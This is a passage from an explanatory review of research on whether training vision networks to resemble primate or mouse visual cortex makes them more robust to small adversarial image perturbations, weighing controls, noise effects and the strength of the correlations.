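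These results don't contradict those from 2020, which came from larger images and much smaller perturbations. They show that the near-equality with adversarial training at small perturbations doesn't extend to the larger perturbations for which robustness researchers usually report results.

### Whether the biological detail was needed

Su and Kempe also tested a front end designed without any measurements of V1. It filters the image with wavelets, which are small wave patterns at several scales and orientations, and averages the strength of the responses over each neighbourhood. They then added Gaussian noise of constant size. In the version shown in the table, clean accuracy was within three percentage points of the VOneNet's, but robust accuracy under PGD was more than twice as high.

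A network therefore doesn't need V1's measured properties to get this kind of robustness, which agrees with the result for uniformly drawn filters. But wavelets are localised, oriented filters much like the Gabor filters in the simulated V1, and random filters gave almost no protection. So the general form of V1's filters may well help, even if the exact distribution of their properties doesn't.

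Su and Kempe concluded that the VOneNet also needs its particular form of neural noise, because simpler kinds removed nearly all of its robustness. Their comparison changed the amount of noise as well as its form. In their settings, the neural noise added to a response of size z has a variance of

$$\frac{0.35z + 0.07}{0.35^2} \approx 2.9z + 0.57$$

One of the simpler kinds of noise had a variance of z, and the others had a constant variance of at most 0.12. Every alternative was therefore weaker than the noise it replaced, so the VOneNet may simply have needed more noise.

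### Training a network towards IT

In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) trained networks to respond more like IT instead of V1. They recorded from electrode arrays in the IT cortex of six macaques, then adjusted all the weights of CORnet-S to bring its late-stage responses closer to the recordings while keeping it accurate at recognising objects.

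Dapello and colleagues trained 30 models, using six weights for the IT target and five random starts for each weight. They measured each model's similarity to IT on animals left out of its training, and its robustness under PGD at an L-infinity limit of a quarter of one brightness level. Across the models, IT similarity correlated at more than 0.8 with robustness and also with agreement with human behaviour.

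This correlation is much better evidence of cause than a similar one across downloaded models, because the researchers kept the architecture the same and varied how closely the networks had to match IT. Testing on other monkeys also shows that the networks learned something shared between animals, beyond features specific to particular neurons.

The correlation of 0.82 is less precise than it would be with 30 independent models. With independent models, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.65 to 0.91. If the five models at each weight amounted to a single observation, it would run from 0.03 to 0.98. A heavier weight also constrains the network more, whatever the target contains. In the mouse experiment, a constraint with no useful brain information accounted for about half the gain, so the IT correlation alone can't show how much of the benefit came from IT.

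The improvements in robustness and behaviour extended to images with different statistics, but not to object categories missing from the IT training data. This limit bears on the first explanation, because if the networks had learned a generally IT-like way of processing images, the protection should have carried over to new objects. But the recordings may have covered too few categories, and Dapello and colleagues call for larger neural datasets.

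### What the two kinds of intervention support

Training for robustness improves V1 predictivity, and training on recordings from mouse V1 or macaque IT improves robustness. Shao and colleagues found that some networks trained on human brain scans also became more robust. Under the second explanation, training on brain data would not improve robustness, so that explanation can't be complete.

The first explanation doesn't easily explain the control results, since shuffled similarities, pixel similarities, uniformly drawn filters and wavelets all gave some or all of the benefit of the biological version. The fourth explanation can explain much of the disagreement between large comparisons of models, but not why training the same architecture differently changes its robustness.

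The results fit best with a third property that explains both brain-likeness and robustness, and the most likely candidate is stability under small changes of any kind. When images had the highest level of random noise, the mouse-trained networks classified them with about 50% accuracy, compared with 20% for ordinary networks. The VOneNets learned to classify from noisy responses. The layerwise networks that matched V1 without adversarial training were also trained on noisy images. A preference for coarse detail seems a less likely candidate, given the partial correlation and the experiments that changed the preference directly.

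The evidence for stability as the explanation is still indirect. A good test would measure how much each network's responses shift under small random and adversarial changes to its input, before and after training on brain data. It would then compare brain-trained networks with networks that reached the same stability without brain data. If the brain-trained networks were still more robust, brain data would be improving robustness through something other than stability.

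The gains from brain data were all measured against very small perturbations. The mouse-trained network's median perturbation was below one brightness level, the VOneNets did well against L-infinity changes of up to one level, and the IT correlation was measured at a quarter of a level. These results don't show that brain data can replace adversarial training against attacks of ordinary size.

### Selecting, training and explaining with a brain score

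Someone choosing among existing models needs no causal claim at all. The correlation only has to hold in the collection they are choosing from. If scores and robust accuracies follow normal distributions, the model with the highest brain score out of N should have a robust accuracy above the average by

$$r \times E_N \ \text{standard deviations}$$

where E_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal values. For 144 models, E_N is about 2.6. With the correlation of 0.31 that Hoak and colleagues found for average neural scores under their weakest attack, the chosen model would be about 0.8 standard deviations above average. With the correlation of 0.17 under their strongest attack, it would be about 0.45 above. That is better than choosing at random, but anyone who can run the models can attack them and measure robustness directly.

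Using the score as a training target requires the stronger claim that raising the score also raises robustness. Whether it does depends on how training raises the score. Li and colleagues matched similarities between images because networks with different representations can reach the same neural predictivity. For example, the VOneNets with and without noise had nearly equal V1 scores but very different robustness.

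An engineer can use training that works whether or not the benefit comes from biology. But if pixel similarities or wavelets give the same protection, there is little reason to record from thousands of neurons. Brain data would have to protect models better than those targets do, or add to the protection from adversarial training. Both Li and colleagues and the VOneNet group suggested combining their methods with adversarial training as a next step.

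Neuroscientists may want to reason in the opposite direction and treat robustness as a sign that a network is a good model of the brain. This works only if robustness goes with similarity in the respect they are studying, though neither has to cause the other. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, adversarial robustness was the only measure that predicted how well networks accounted for neural responses to naturalistic images; standard measures of how well networks recognise unusual images did not. In Prince and colleagues' recordings from IT, a robust network was also a better guide to targeted image changes.

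However, the inference fails for some measures, such as how closely a model's category evidence agrees with that of monkeys. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* reports that robustness training made models of brain responses more stable but less accurate at predicting brain data. It also reports that a sparser map from network features to brain responses improved stability without reducing accuracy. Part of a brain model's fragility can therefore come from the fitted map, and a researcher who attributes all of it to the network may reject a good model.

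A good model of the brain should also have limited robustness, because the IT sites that Guo and colleagues attacked were about as sensitive as units in adversarially trained networks.
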